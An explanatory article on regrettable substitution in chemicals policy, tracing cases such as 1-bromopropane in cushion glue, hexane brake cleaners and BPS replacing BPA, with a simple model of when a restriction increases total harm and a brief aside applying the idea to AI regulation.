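# Regrettable substitution: when rules on a well-studied product shift use to less-studied ones

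## The idea and where it came from

Regrettable substitution is the replacement of a product known to be harmful with one that turns out to be as harmful or worse. It commonly follows a ban or new restriction. When the old product becomes illegal, expensive or embarrassing to use, its users still need something that does the same job, so they switch to the closest available alternative. The term comes from chemicals policy, but the concern applies wherever a government restricts one product and not its substitutes.

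### A new solvent for cushion glue

One example is the solvent 1-bromopropane, also sold as n-propyl bromide. Factories that make foam seat cushions stick the foam together with spray adhesive, which needs a solvent to carry it. Traditional solvents included acetone, which catches fire easily, and methylene chloride, a suspected carcinogen. In *Successful Engineering Controls for 1-, and 2-Bromopropane Exposures in Spray Adhesive Applications* (2002), investigators from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace health, described 1-bromopropane as an appealing newer alternative because it was less flammable than acetone and potentially less toxic than methylene chloride.

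Concern about the ozone layer led to a similar shift. *Urinary Bromide and Breathing Zone Concentrations of 1-Bromopropane from Workers* (Hanley, Petersen and colleagues, 2006) reports that until 1998 manufacturers mostly used 1-bromopropane inside closed equipment, to make drugs, pesticides and other chemicals. That year an industry consortium asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list it as an alternative to ozone-depleting solvents, and its use spread to metal degreasing, electronics cleaning and glue. In *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*, Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues (2015) class it as a drop-in replacement, one that a firm can use without redesigning its product or process. They write that reports of severe nerve damage appeared within months of the switch.

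*Severe neurotoxicity associated with exposure to the solvent 1-bromopropane (n-propyl bromide)* (Majersik, Caravati and Steffens, 2007) describes six cushion gluers who were exposed to the solvent at work. Five had breathed the vapour for 30 to 40 hours a week over three years, and the sixth for three months. Exposure peaked in the final month, when the ventilation fans were off. All six had pain or abnormal sensations in their legs, and five had trouble walking. The air during gluing contained an average of 130 parts per million (ppm) of the solvent, and the seven-hour average was 108 ppm. The EPA had proposed a limit of 25 ppm. Two years later, the two worst-affected patients had barely improved, and three of the six still had chronic nerve pain.

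Measurements by Hanley and colleagues of 30 workers at two cushion plants suggest that the workplace with the switched-off fans was not unusual. The 13 workers who sprayed adhesive typically breathed 92 ppm of 1-bromopropane, and every reading for a sprayer exceeded 25 ppm. Workers doing other tasks typically breathed 11 ppm. The researchers also used biomonitoring, which tracks exposure by measuring chemicals in urine or blood. The body releases bromide as it breaks down 1-bromopropane, and after nearly three days away from work the sprayers still had about 27 times as much bromide in their urine as unexposed office workers. The study measured exposure to the solvent and did not look for illness.

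The best evidence that the solvent itself did the damage comes from *Neurologic Abnormalities in Workers of a 1-Bromopropane Factory* (2004), which included a comparison group. It surveyed 27 women at a plant producing the solvent and matched 23 of them by age with women from a beer factory. Fifteen of the solvent workers and none of the brewery workers had a weakened sense of vibration in the feet.

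"Drop-in" could also be a misleading description of a substitute that was safe only after changes to the equipment and workplace. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported two further patients in *Neurologic Illness Associated with Occupational Exposure to the Solvent 1-Bromopropane* (2008). One was a dry cleaner who had switched from perchloroethylene, a possible carcinogen that several states were moving to restrict, to a product made almost wholly of 1-bromopropane. Within weeks he had headaches, tingling and twitching muscles. To use the new solvent safely, a dry cleaner had to adjust the machine's heating cycles, replace rubber seals, upgrade the vapour controls and ventilate the shop.

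### Hazard, exposure and risk

The EPA's handling of the solvent depends on the distinction between hazard, exposure and risk, which is used throughout chemicals policy. Hazard is a product's capacity to do harm, exposure is the amount of contact that people or the environment have with it, and risk is the likelihood and size of the harm that results from the two together. The sprayers and the sewing-machine operators in the cushion plants faced the same hazard, but the sprayers had about eight times the exposure and so a much higher risk.

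In a 2003 notice, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, the EPA proposed to accept 1-bromopropane, subject to conditions, as a substitute for ozone-depleting solvents in cleaning, aerosols and adhesives. By May 2007 it had accepted the solvent for industrial cleaning but proposed, in a second notice under the same title (2007), to reject it for adhesives and aerosols, where CDC noted that exposures were higher. At the end of 2008 there was still no federal exposure limit for workers. In December 2022 the EPA concluded that the chemical as a whole presents an unreasonable risk, according to *n-Propyl Bromide*, a fact sheet from TURI, the Massachusetts institute for reducing the use of toxic chemicals. The EPA proposed restrictions in *1-Bromopropane (1-BP); Regulation under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), 26 years after the industry's petition.

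Part of the delay came from uncertainty about how much exposure was safe. Hanley and colleagues found exposure limits in circulation that ranged from 10 ppm to 156 ppm, depending on who had estimated them. A sprayer breathing 92 ppm was exposed to about nine times the lowest limit but was well under the highest.

The case reports establish that 1-bromopropane crippled some of the people who used it, but they are not enough to determine whether the switch did net harm. That calculation would require the incidence of 1-bromopropane poisoning, which CDC described as unknown, and the number of cancers that using less methylene chloride may have prevented, which case reports cannot provide.

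### Brake cleaner in California

*Worker Exposure to Volatile Organic Compounds in the Vehicle Repair Industry* (Wilson, Hammond and colleagues, 2007) reports that California's air-quality rules "inadvertently created a market" for vehicle-repair spray cleaners made with hexane from 1990, and with blends of hexane and acetone from 1997. An estimated 3.7 million cans of brake cleaner containing both were sold in the state in fiscal year 2000. Commercial hexane contains a form called n-hexane, which the liver converts into a compound that damages nerves, and acetone appears to make the damage worse and longer lasting. In *n-Hexane-related peripheral neuropathy among automotive technicians*, Harrison, Israel and colleagues (2001) described a mechanic with nerve damage in the limbs and summarised two more cases, the first identified in the trade.

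Unlike 1-bromopropane, n-hexane was already known to be toxic when the air-quality rules steered the trade towards it. Toxicologists had identified it as a nerve poison in 1964, and it had injured printers, sandal makers and furniture workers.

California's decision to remove chlorinated solvents, such as perchloroethylene and methylene chloride, from repair shops came too late to explain the injuries. When Wilson (2001) discussed the decision in *Environmental Regulations and Occupational Hazards in the Automotive Repair Industry*, it was recent and the first mechanics were already ill. He warned that hexane use might now rise further in the roughly 5,000 shops that used the chlorinated products.

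The scale of the harm is also uncertain. Across 23 repair jobs, Wilson and colleagues measured an average of 36 milligrams of hexane per cubic metre of air. Half of it was n-hexane, or roughly 5 ppm, a tenth of the workplace limit of 50 ppm. According to a *California Hazard Alert* on n-hexane, hosted by the workplace-safety library eLCOSH, known cases of nerve damage occurred at levels only a little above that limit, so a typical mechanic's exposure was below the levels in those cases. Bates and colleagues (2019), in *Hexane exposure and persistent peripheral neuropathy in automotive technicians*, later tested 830 mechanics in the San Francisco Bay Area and found only limited evidence linking solvents to lasting nerve damage. They note that nerves may have healed in the intervening years, or that the worst affected mechanics may have left the trade. Still, the evidence supports a few real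 injuries rather than an epidemic.

### How the law handles chemicals

The main chemicals laws tend to act late and on one substance at a time. *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The EU's law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires companies to supply data on their substances and puts the burden of showing safe use on them. But the EU's chemicals agency issues a registration number once the file is complete and the fee is paid, and any detailed scientific evaluation comes later, for substances that raise specific concerns. In the US, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 puts the burden on the EPA to determine that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. About 62,000 chemicals already in use when the law was introduced stayed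 on the market because they were presumed safe, and the agency has had a duty to evaluate old chemicals as well as new ones only since a 2016 amendment. Worldwide, the Stockholm Convention lists persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lived chemicals that build up in living things, for elimination or restriction. Its reviews can take several years per candidate. Pesticides, medicines and food packaging mostly fall under separate laws.

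### From risk trade-offs to "regrettable substitution"

Regrettable substitutions happened long before the phrase was coined. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers replaced toxic or flammable gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide with chlorofluorocarbons, which were stable and didn't burn. Chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy the ozone layer. The search for replacements for them and similar compounds helped bring 1-bromopropane into workshops.

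John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a framework for the general problem in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They called the danger that a policy aims to reduce the target risk, and any danger that the policy itself creates a countervailing risk. They classified the results by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. When a cushion gluer escaped a cancer risk but suffered nerve damage instead, the same person faced a different kind of harm. The brake-cleaner decision that worried Wilson would have changed both the kind of harm and the people exposed to it. California's regulators acted on a cancer risk to people living or working near repair shops, while any increase in hexane would have put the mechanics inside at risk of nerve damage. A regulator who studied only the neighbours could judge such a decision a success. Graham and Wiener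 wanted regulators to weigh both risks before acting and to look for measures that reduce both at once.

The term "regrettable substitution" came into wider use in chemicals policy around 2010. Many of the people using it wanted hazardous ingredients gone and were frustrated by what replaced them. In *Making regrettable substitution a thing of the past* (2013), Michelle Harvey of the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, contrasted it with "informed substitution" and reported that Walmart had just asked suppliers for the latter. She recommended comparing the possible replacements before choosing one. On this view, the company that picks the ingredient is largely to blame.

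Dosunmu and colleagues return to the role of the law, using the case of PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of thousands of very long-lived chemicals used in products from firefighting foam to textiles. They argue that a restriction names one or a few substances and sets a short deadline, so rushed firms choose something close to what they already use. The new chemical starts out at low volumes, at which long-term toxicity tests are expensive and generally missing, but the law still allows it to be sold. A company that tests thoroughly and gets a bad result has to start its search again, so companies have little incentive to test thoroughly. Years later, regulators begin investigating the replacement. The EU first restricted one PFAS, PFOS, in 2006, and a proposal to restrict the whole family followed only in 2023. In the US, the EPA worked with eight manufacturers to phase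 out another, PFOA, and they met the programme's goals partly by switching to related chemicals that had little hazard data.

This mechanism is plausible and fits the history. But that history covers only one family of chemicals and includes no comparison case in which the law worked differently, so it can't show how much of the outcome regulation caused. Dosunmu and colleagues also put much of the blame on manufacturers, since 3M and DuPont held evidence of harm for decades without disclosing it. They acknowledge that many of the replacements are less toxic and less prone to build up in the body than PFOA and PFOS, though they also persist in the environment.

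Nearly all the article's examples involve missing or weak law: substances were registered before they were evaluated, voluntary agreements did not bind outsiders, and old chemicals were presumed safe. The article calls for basic hazard checks before a substance gets its registration number, and it describes advantages to restricting related chemicals as a group. It gives very little support for leaving the original product on the market, although the title alone might suggest that argument.

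The same question now comes up about AI. Governments have begun to place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but users can switch to foreign models or to open-weight ones, which anyone can download, run and modify. If those alternatives are less tested and have weaker safeguards, a rule meant to reduce harm could increase it, much as the move away from methylene chloride put 1-bromopropane into the air of cushion factories.

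## What makes a substitution regrettable, and how to calculate it

Writers on chemicals policy use the term "regrettable substitution" in at least four ways, so a case can be regrettable under one definition but not another. Zhenova, in *How do you substitute a chemical or material?*, reserves it for replacing a bad option with a worse one. Joseph Allen, a public health researcher at Harvard whose newspaper article the Food Packaging Forum summarised in 2016, also counts replacements that are only equally harmful. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, go further and include a replacement that introduces new risks or shifts the harm "from one concern to another". The Food Packaging Forum's *Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle* uses the term most broadly, for a switch from a known hazard to one not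 yet known, but a paragraph later uses it for a switch between two hazardous substances.

The solvents that injured cushion gluers and mechanics fit different readings of "regrettable". 1-Bromopropane met the "unknown harm" reading as soon as factories began spraying it, because toxicologists knew little about its effects on people. It met the "different harm" reading once doctors linked it to nerve damage. Nobody has shown that it was worse overall than the solvents it replaced. Switching to n-hexane also replaced a cancer risk with nerve damage, but its toxicity was already well known, so the "unknown harm" reading never applied to it.

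New evidence can change the judgment that a substitute is worse, as it did for saccharin, the best-known textbook example. The US banned cyclamate as a suspected carcinogen, and consumers turned to saccharin. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, reported that high-dose animal tests seemed to show more danger from saccharin than from cyclamate, and that Canada had banned saccharin and kept cyclamate. On that evidence the American substitute was worse, though the type of harm was the same. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, after research indicated that it caused tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not operate in people, so it probably wasn't a worse substitute.

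Only the "worse" and "no better" readings require comparing the two products. Switching from a product that causes a common cancer to one that causes a rare rash would count as regrettable on the "different harm" reading, and switching to almost any new product would count on the "unknown harm" reading. The Conversation's *What that BPA-free label isn't telling you* points out that a less-studied substitute might turn out to be safer. A different or unknown harm is a good reason to investigate a substitute, but it doesn't establish that switching was a mistake.

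### Hindsight, foresight and partial success

Jacobs and colleagues write of replacements that were "subsequently found to be toxic themselves". That is a judgment in hindsight, and it can describe the product accurately while unfairly faulting the people who chose it. Whipple cites the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme, which caused numerous cases of the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome and, he thought, did more harm than good. When officials launched it, waiting for more analysis seemed riskier. He contrasts such decisions with those in which regulators ignored foreseeable harms. The harm from the shift to n-hexane was foreseeable. 1-Bromopropane is a harder case, because the reports of severe injuries came only after factories had adopted it.

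Judging a decision by what people knew at the time requires some standard for how hard they should have looked. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set one in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), which struck down a US ban on asbestos products. The EPA had to compare the harms once an interested party produced credible evidence that the likely substitutes were toxic, but it did not have to seek out and test every possible substitute. In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, Sunstein (1996) argues that investigating substitutes first makes more sense when the answer is likely to change the decision, and less when the inquiry is expensive or the original product will do serious harm in the meantime. He admits that this is circular, because an agency needs some idea of what it would find before it can tell whether looking is worthwhile.

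A substitute can also be an improvement even if regulators later restrict it. Sweetman (2020), in *A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry*, suggests that a substitution could be considered regrettable if the substitute inevitably comes under regulatory scrutiny itself, which seems too strict. A chemical that does half the harm of its predecessor may well deserve its own restriction later, but switching to it would still have halved the harm from those uses. Sweetman also describes a clear success. From 1964, detergent makers replaced a group of cleaning agents called branched alkylbenzene sulfonates with straight-chained versions. This small change made the molecule readily biodegradable, so even a structural analogue, a chemical whose molecule closely resembles the original's, can be much better than what it replaces.

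Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, argues that regulators should aim for the largest gap between the harm they remove and the harm they add, rather than ignore side effects or insist on having none. He cites official figures from 1997 showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The deaths were a reason to redesign the airbags, but they did not mean that cars were safer without them. Airbags didn't replace a banned product, but the same reasoning applies to substitutes that do.

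### Careless drivers and moving factories

Regrettable substitution is easy to confuse with the Peltzman effect, another side effect of regulation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, call this "lulling" and distinguish it from substitution.

Car regulation has produced arguments about both risk-taking and switching products. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features compulsory, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found evidence "broadly consistent" with drivers taking more risks afterwards. By Whipple's summary, extra pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had virtually cancelled out the fall in driver deaths. Rascoff and Revesz describe a 1992 case in which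 a federal appeals court held that regulators had not properly considered whether a fuel-economy standard would make large cars more expensive and push buyers into smaller or older ones, which protect their occupants less well. A dissenting judge thought the agency had considered this and reasonably rejected it.

Later research was less pessimistic than Peltzman. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, but they used aggregate data, which makes it hard to tell what individual drivers did. Evidence about how drivers respond to safety devices is of little use in predicting whether the users of a banned solvent will switch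 to a worse one.

The other is carbon leakage. When one country charges factories for their greenhouse gas emissions, some production may move to a country that does not. The steel or cement is the same but is made elsewhere, whereas in a regrettable substitution users switch to a different product, often with a less familiar hazard. The two overlap when users switch to a different product that is also made abroad. Leakage alone rarely makes a policy backfire, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. If 60% of the lost production moves abroad to equally clean factories, global emissions still fall by 40% of that production's former emissions.

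### The calculation

The net effect of a restriction depends on how much use the product loses, where that use goes, and how harmful each destination is. The fraction of lost use that moves to a given substitute is its diversion share. The change in total harm is then

$$\Delta H = U \times \left(\sum_i d_i h_i - h_0\right)$$

where $U$ is the lost use, $d_i$ is the diversion share of substitute $i$, $h_i$ is the harm that substitute does per use, and $h_0$ is the harm that the original did per use. A positive answer means that the restriction increased harm. People who stop altogether add nothing to the sum.

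One "use" must mean one completed job, so if a mechanic needs two cans of the substitute for a job that used to take one, both cans count. Harm per use also depends on exposure, so 1-bromopropane does far less harm inside sealed equipment than when sprayed from a gun.

In an invented example, a ban removes from the market 100,000 cans a year of a cleaner that injured 2 people per 10,000 cans. Half of the lost use moves to cleaner A, which injures 3 people per 10,000 cans. A fifth moves to cleaner B, which injures 0.5 per 10,000, and the other 30% of use stops. For every 10,000 cans removed, A causes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 injuries and B causes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, for a total of 1.6, compared with 2 before the ban. Across all 100,000 cans, the ban prevents 4 injuries a year, although the most popular replacement is 50% more dangerous than the original.

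Now suppose that A and the banned cleaner are the same as before, but cleaner B is not on sale and its users choose A instead. A's diversion share rises to 70%, injuries per 10,000 lost cans rise to 2.1, and the ban causes one extra injury a year.

With only one substitute, the ban breaks even when the substitute's harm per use, divided by the original's, equals 1 divided by the diversion share:

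| Share of lost use that moves to the substitute | Harm per use at which the ban breaks even (original = 1) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

A substitute exactly as harmful as the original meets the usual definition of a regrettable substitution, but the ban still reduces total harm unless every user switches. When a manufacturer swaps one ingredient for another in everything it sells, the diversion share is 100%, so any worse ingredient increases total harm. If a government restricts a product that some people can do without, total harm increases only if the substitute's extra harm to people who switch exceeds the harm avoided by people who quit.

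The formula needs adjusting for some rules. If a rule burdens a product instead of banning it, some people keep using it, and the calculation should include any benefit from safer use. A reassuring label on the substitute could also attract people who never used the original. Rascoff and Revesz add that analysts tend to look only for harmful side effects, not beneficial ones. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts had the unintended benefit of reducing deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide.

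Comparing different harms also requires a common unit. Sunstein suggests counting years of life, adjusted for quality. By that measure, a rule that saves thirteen children and endangers fifteen elderly people could still be worthwhile. He doubts any single unit captures everything people reasonably care about, such as whether they accepted the risk voluntarily.

Analysts can also easily count too much harm against the substitute. Wiener warns that only the additional risk matters, and the asbestos ruling is an example of what happens when total risk is used instead. The EPA predicted that banning asbestos pipe would save three or four lives over 13 years. The Fifth Circuit contrasted this with an estimate of up to 20 cancer deaths a year from plants making PVC, the most likely replacement. But that estimate covered all PVC production, most of which would have gone ahead without the ban. If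 deaths rise in proportion to output, a rise in PVC production of about 1% to 1.5% would have cancelled out the lives saved. That is small enough to make the court's worry reasonable, although the court didn't do this calculation. The court also mentioned that strict controls might cut the 20 deaths a year to one, in which case production would have had to rise by roughly 23% to 31%.

### The argument against burdening a studied product

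A serious argument against restricting a well-studied product is that its users can manage the danger, because decades of research have revealed what it does and at what exposure. They still need the job done, so a restriction sends them to less-studied alternatives. Whipple quotes the writer Peter Huber's observation that most new products replace existing risks rather than add to them. A regulator who looks at one product at a time can therefore mistake a transfer of risk for a reduction. A death caused by the substitute counts as much as one caused by the original product or, in the words of the Fifth Circuit, "a death is a death". The World Economic Forum's *Why are mislabelled risks dangerous?* (2015) extends the argument to public stigma, which can lead consumers to accept chemicals that they might otherwise reject.

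For the argument to succeed in a particular case, four premises have to hold:

1. The rule bites, meaning that it substantially reduces use of the studied product.
2. Users switch to a substitute rather than stop.
3. The substitute does at least as much harm per use.
4. The law does not reach the substitute in time to prevent that harm.

Whipple wrote that no one knew how prevalent such cases were, and that many, if not most, safety measures worked without conspicuous side effects. Wiener was "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, but conceded that this is difficult to test.

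A rule may have little effect because the market has already moved away from the product. By the time of the asbestos ruling, nearly all new vehicles had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the Fifth Circuit thought a ban for those vehicles appeared reasonable. It objected to banning asbestos replacement brakes for older cars designed around them, because substitutes might brake worse and kill people. Companies also drop ingredients without any ban, as when General Mills removed genetically modified ingredients from Cheerios to meet what it took to be consumer demand. If use of a product was falling just as fast before the rule, or in places without one, the rule did not cause the switch.

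Rising sales of a substitute are weak evidence that users switched rather than stopped, since the buyers may be new. A better measure is the total use of every product that does the same job. If that total falls after a restriction, compared with similar places that had none, some people have stopped. The more people stop, the more harmful the substitute has to be for the restriction to backfire.

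The premise that opponents of a restriction most often leave unproven is that the substitute does at least as much harm as the original. Whipple cites a warning that the main alternatives to EDB, a pesticide, "may not be any safer" and had received less study. This is a fair criticism of a regulator who hasn't checked the alternatives, but it shows only that a ban would be risky, not that it would turn out badly. Evidence that the substitute does less harm at the exposures people actually experience would refute the premise. Even when the premise is true, it may not be enough to show that a ban increases harm. If only 60% of users switch and the substitute does 1.2 times the original's harm, the result is still 28% less harm than the lost use would have caused.

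Opponents have better evidence that the law is slow. The Food Packaging Forum cites an estimate by the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, that the EU takes about 20 years to ban a hazardous chemical. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* explains that companies have to register a new substance in the EU only when its volume exceeds one tonne a year. Several substitutes, each used in small quantities, can therefore replace one high-volume product with little assessment.

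Regulators can restrict a substitute soon after the original product. When the EPA suspended the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in 1974, their manufacturer, Shell, objected that the likely substitute, heptachlor, posed an identical cancer risk. Rascoff and Revesz report that the court rejected this objection because no law required the agency to address every hazard at once. The EPA suspended most uses of heptachlor in December 1975, little more than a year after it acted on the other two. A general limit that already covers the substitute, such as a cap on solvent vapour in workplaces, would also refute the premise that the substitute is unregulated.

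Even if all four premises hold, regulators could restrict the substitutes as well as the original. In 1987 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) dropped its plans for a formal rule on methylene chloride in household products and asked for warning labels instead, according to its *Statement Of Policy For Methylene Chloride*. It later refused a petition for a ban, partly because manufacturers might switch to something more harmful. The Consumer Federation of America replied that the CPSC should then regulate the substitutes too. In 1989 a federal appeals court sided with the CPSC in an opinion by Judge Buckley.

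## Replacement by a close chemical relative: bisphenol A and "BPA-free" products

One of the best-known examples of regrettable substitution is bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in hard plastics, can linings and till receipts. Manufacturers replaced some of it with two close chemical relatives, bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF). In the standard account, regulators restricted BPA because it mimics the hormone oestrogen, manufacturers switched to relatives that do the same, and shoppers bought "BPA-free" products that were no safer. This account fits till receipts well, but food cans and baby bottles much less well.

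### Why the replacements resemble the original

A BPA molecule is two phenol rings joined by a small bridge. Each ring has six carbon atoms and a reactive group of oxygen and hydrogen at its outer end. Because both ends react, manufacturers can link BPA into long chains. Some chains form polycarbonate, a clear, hard plastic once common in baby bottles. Others form epoxy resin, which lines food cans to keep the food off the metal. Small amounts of BPA escape from both materials. *Effects of Behavioral, Clinical, and Policy Interventions in Reducing Human Exposure* (Sieck, Bruening and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial in which 75 people ate a serving of canned soup every day for five days and fresh soup for another five. Their urine contained 95% less BPA after the fresh soup than after the canned soup.

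Till receipts use BPA as a "developer" in the coating of thermal paper. The developer reacts with a colourless dye and turns it dark wherever the printer applies heat. The BPA sits loose in the coating, so it rubs off on fingers. A receipt carries 250 to 1,000 times as much BPA as a can of food, according to *We got rid of BPA in some products* (Guynup, 2024).

BPA affects the body because it contains a phenol ring, as does oestradiol, the main natural oestrogen. Oestradiol fits into a pocket in proteins called oestrogen receptors, which then switch genes on or off. BPA fits the same pocket, though less tightly. British researchers knew by 1936 that BPA mimicked oestrogen, and they investigated it as a possible drug two decades before the plastics industry began using it.

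BPS and BPF keep both of BPA's phenol rings and differ only in the bridge between them. The rings make them easy to substitute for BPA because they react in much the same way in manufacturing, but the rings also fit the estrogen receptor. When detergent makers switched to straight-chained cleaning agents, they could change the part of the molecule that caused the trouble and keep the part that cleaned. In BPA, the rings are both useful and the source of the trouble, so a structural analogue is likely to share the hazard.

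### Restrictions, and switches that came before them

Governments began with products for babies. The EU banned BPA from infant feeding bottles in June 2011, according to *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data*, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned it from baby bottles and sippy cups in 2012. France passed a law in 2012 to ban it from all materials that touch food. In 2018 the EU extended its ban to plastic bottles and packaging for the food of children under three. *Annex XVII to REACH*, published by the EU's chemicals agency (ECHA), limits BPA in thermal paper to 0.02% by weight from 2 January 2020, mainly to protect cashiers. In December 2024 the EU adopted a general ban on BPA in food-contact materials, with rules for other hazardous bisphenols.

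Many companies had moved away from BPA before these restrictions. In April 2008 a US government report linked BPA to cancers, early puberty and behavioural changes in laboratory animals, and the *Washington Post* publicised the findings. By the time the FDA acted in 2012, manufacturers had abandoned BPA in baby bottles, and the chemical industry's trade association had petitioned for the change. *Urinary Concentrations of Bisphenol A and Three Other Bisphenols in Convenience Samples* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2015) reports that one major American maker of receipt paper began replacing BPA with BPS in 2006, before any of the restrictions. Publicity and the fear of future rules therefore explain part of the switch, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the rules themselves.

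### What "BPA-free" leaves out

A "BPA-free" label doesn't identify what replaced the BPA. Laura Vandenberg, an endocrinologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Guynup that people did not really know at the time that manufacturers were using BPS instead. A company that switched to BPS could use the same label as one that redesigned its product without bisphenols, so shoppers couldn't tell the products apart.

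Some BPA-free products contain no chemical relatives of BPA, so Guynup goes too far in writing that BPA-free products in general contain them. Glass and steel bottles are BPA-free, and Ye and colleagues list several alternatives that are not bisphenols, including Tritan, a tough clear plastic, and the polyester used in most drinks bottles. Yang and Yu (2025), in *A health conundrum of bisphenol A and its alternatives*, propose requiring companies to name the substitute on the label. That would let buyers and researchers see what replaced BPA, although few shoppers could judge the chemistry for themselves.

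### How much BPS took BPA's place

The body gets rid of bisphenols within about a day, so urine levels show recent exposure. Ye and colleagues measured bisphenols in 616 frozen urine samples from adult volunteers in Atlanta, collected at eight points between 2000 and 2014. The typical BPA level fell from 2.07 micrograms per litre in 2010 to 0.36 in 2014. BPS was detectable in 25% of samples in 2000 and 74% in 2014, but its typical level never rose above 0.25 micrograms per litre. BPF showed no trend, perhaps because some of it comes from foods such as mustard, where it occurs naturally. The volunteers all worked at one site, and some may have given several samples, so the trends may not hold for the wider population.

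Better data come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which tests a representative sample of Americans. In 2013–14 it found BPA in 95.7% of urine samples, BPS in 89.4% and BPF in 66.5%. But the median BPA level in adults, 1.24 micrograms per litre, was still more than three times that of either replacement.

In *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (2024), Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues used the same survey to study Proposition 65, a Californian law that requires businesses to warn people about significant exposures to listed chemicals. The requirement gives companies a reason to remove those chemicals. California listed BPA in 2013, took it off the list after a court case and listed it again in 2015. Between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 survey rounds, the national median for BPA fell by 15%, while the median for BPS, which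 was not listed, rose by 20%.

The evidence that the law caused this apparent substitution is weak. Knox and colleagues compared Californians with other Americans before and after the listing and found that BPA fell no faster in California. They think companies reformulated their products for the whole country, as manufacturers had told them in interviews. That is plausible, but the result would have been the same if the law had had no effect. BPA had also been falling for years. According to *Determining EDC exposure*, an article on measuring hormone-disrupting chemicals, the average for American women halved between 2003–04 and 2013–14, from 2.8 to 1.4 micrograms per gram of creatinine, a waste product that researchers use to correct for diluted urine. The BPS figures cover only two survey rounds, and the rise in the average between them was not statistically significant.

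The percentages also make the replacement look more complete than it was, because BPS started from a much lower level. Among women, BPA fell by 0.2 micrograms per gram of creatinine between those two rounds, while BPS rose by 0.05. From 2003–04 to 2015–16, BPA fell by 1.6 and BPS ended at 0.53. Even if BPS started at zero, its rise equaled only about a third of the fall in BPA. The comparison is rough because urine levels measure exposure rather than sales, and the body may handle the two chemicals differently. *Determining EDC exposure* also argues that indirect laboratory methods, which convert the body's breakdown products back into the original chemical before measuring it, are inaccurate.

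Receipts fit the pattern of regrettable substitution more closely. After the EU decided in 2016 to restrict BPA in thermal paper, the European Commission asked ECHA to track what replaced it. The amount of BPS in thermal paper nearly doubled between 2016 and 2017, according to *Bisphenol A in receipts are being replaced with its equally harmful cousin*, an article from the campaign group ChemSec. According to Chemycal's *Bisphenol S has replaced bisphenol A in thermal paper*, manufacturers sold 187,000 tonnes of BPS-based paper in the EU in 2019, the last year before the limit took effect, and BPA-based paper still had 29% of the market. ECHA expected BPS-based paper to reach 307,000 tonnes by 2022, or 61% of the total.

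That last figure is a forecast, and it leaves 39% of the market for other developers. Some of these, such as Pergafast 201 from the chemical company BASF, contain no bisphenol. But Plasteurope's *Plastics and Health* describes the alternatives to BPA and BPS as not yet evaluated, so "bisphenol-free" receipts could have the same problem as "BPA-free" bottles.

BPF seems to have been a minor replacement in Europe. Yang and Yu give its registered volume for 2023 as 10 to 100 tonnes, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes for BPS. *Biomonitoring of bisphenol A, S, and F in urine samples from children* found BPA and BPS in some Finnish children aged three to six, but BPF in none.

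### Mice, cells and people

Some of the evidence against both BPA and its replacements began with accidents in the laboratory of Patricia Hunt, a reproductive biologist now at Washington State University. In 1998 her group was studying mutant mice whose eggs had chromosome defects when the healthy comparison mice developed the same problem. Normally 1.8% of their eggs had misaligned chromosomes, but over eight months the figure ranged from 9% to 40%, according to *The controls that got out of control*. The cause was BPA leaking from plastic cages and water bottles that an unsuitable detergent had damaged.

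The laboratory moved its mice into cages made of polysulphone, a more stable plastic built from BPA and diphenyl sulphone. These worked for years, until damaged cages disturbed the results again, which Hunt calls déjà vu in Physics World's *Replacement bisphenols are endocrine disrupters too*. Her team then gave newborn male mice equal doses of BPA, BPS, BPF, BPAF or diphenyl sulphone. Discover's *BPA Replacements Harm Reproductive Health in Mice* reported in 2018 that all the bisphenols caused chromosome abnormalities in the cells that become sperm, and that the effects lasted for several generations.

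Because the doses were equal, this is a fair comparison of hazard, at least in those mice, but its relevance to people is less clear. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), describes a similar study of BPA that counted the points at which chromosomes exchange DNA in developing sperm. In one strain of mouse, the average fell from 22.27 to 21.50 at a low dose and to 21.87 at a dose 25 times higher. In another strain, BPA had no detectable effect. It is hard to estimate the risk to humans from a drop of about 3% that depends on the strain of mouse and shrinks at the higher dose.

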